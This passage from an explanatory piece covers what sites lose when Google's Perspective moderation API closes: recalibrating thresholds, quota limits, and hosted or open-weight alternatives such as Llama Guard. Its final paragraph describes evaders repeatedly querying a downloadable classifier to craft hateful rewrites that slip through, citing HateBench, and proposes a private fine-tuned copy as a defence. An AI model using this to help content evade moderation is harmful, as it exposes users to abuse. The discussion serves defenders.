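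A site that replaces Perspective needs to choose new thresholds, because a threshold of 0.8 on one classifier has no fixed equivalent on another. While both classifiers are available, the site should run them on the same posts, label a sample and set the new thresholds from the results. It should also save Perspective's scores for later comparison. The free quota of about one request a second allows a site to score about 86,000 comments a day, and Jigsaw stopped considering requests for larger quotas in February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 research datasets, but a site's own comments will be more useful for setting its thresholds.

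Small sites may have little time for such comparisons. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for users of the Discourse forum software, one administrator noticed Perspective's closure only while switching off its plugin. Others recommended an LLM instead. One user had found an older Gemini model inadequate, and another suggested trying a current version.

Moving to another hosted service can recreate the same dependence. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service is also free, has fixed categories and offers a "latest" version that can change without the customer doing anything. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers only seven languages and was trained on data that Jigsaw released. With models such as Llama Guard, the site can write its own policy but has to keep track of every change to it. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues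 recommend models with downloadable weights and clearly numbered versions.

A downloaded model stays available and unchanged until the site using it replaces it. But evaders can download it too, and test as many drafts as they like without risking an account. In *HateBench*, the strongest program's rewrites got through at least about twice as often when the program could query the real classifier instead of a surrogate. A site can keep some of the protection of a private classifier by training the public model further on its own labelled posts and not releasing the result. Evaders could still practise on the public version, so the site should test how many of the rewrites that fool it also fool the private one.
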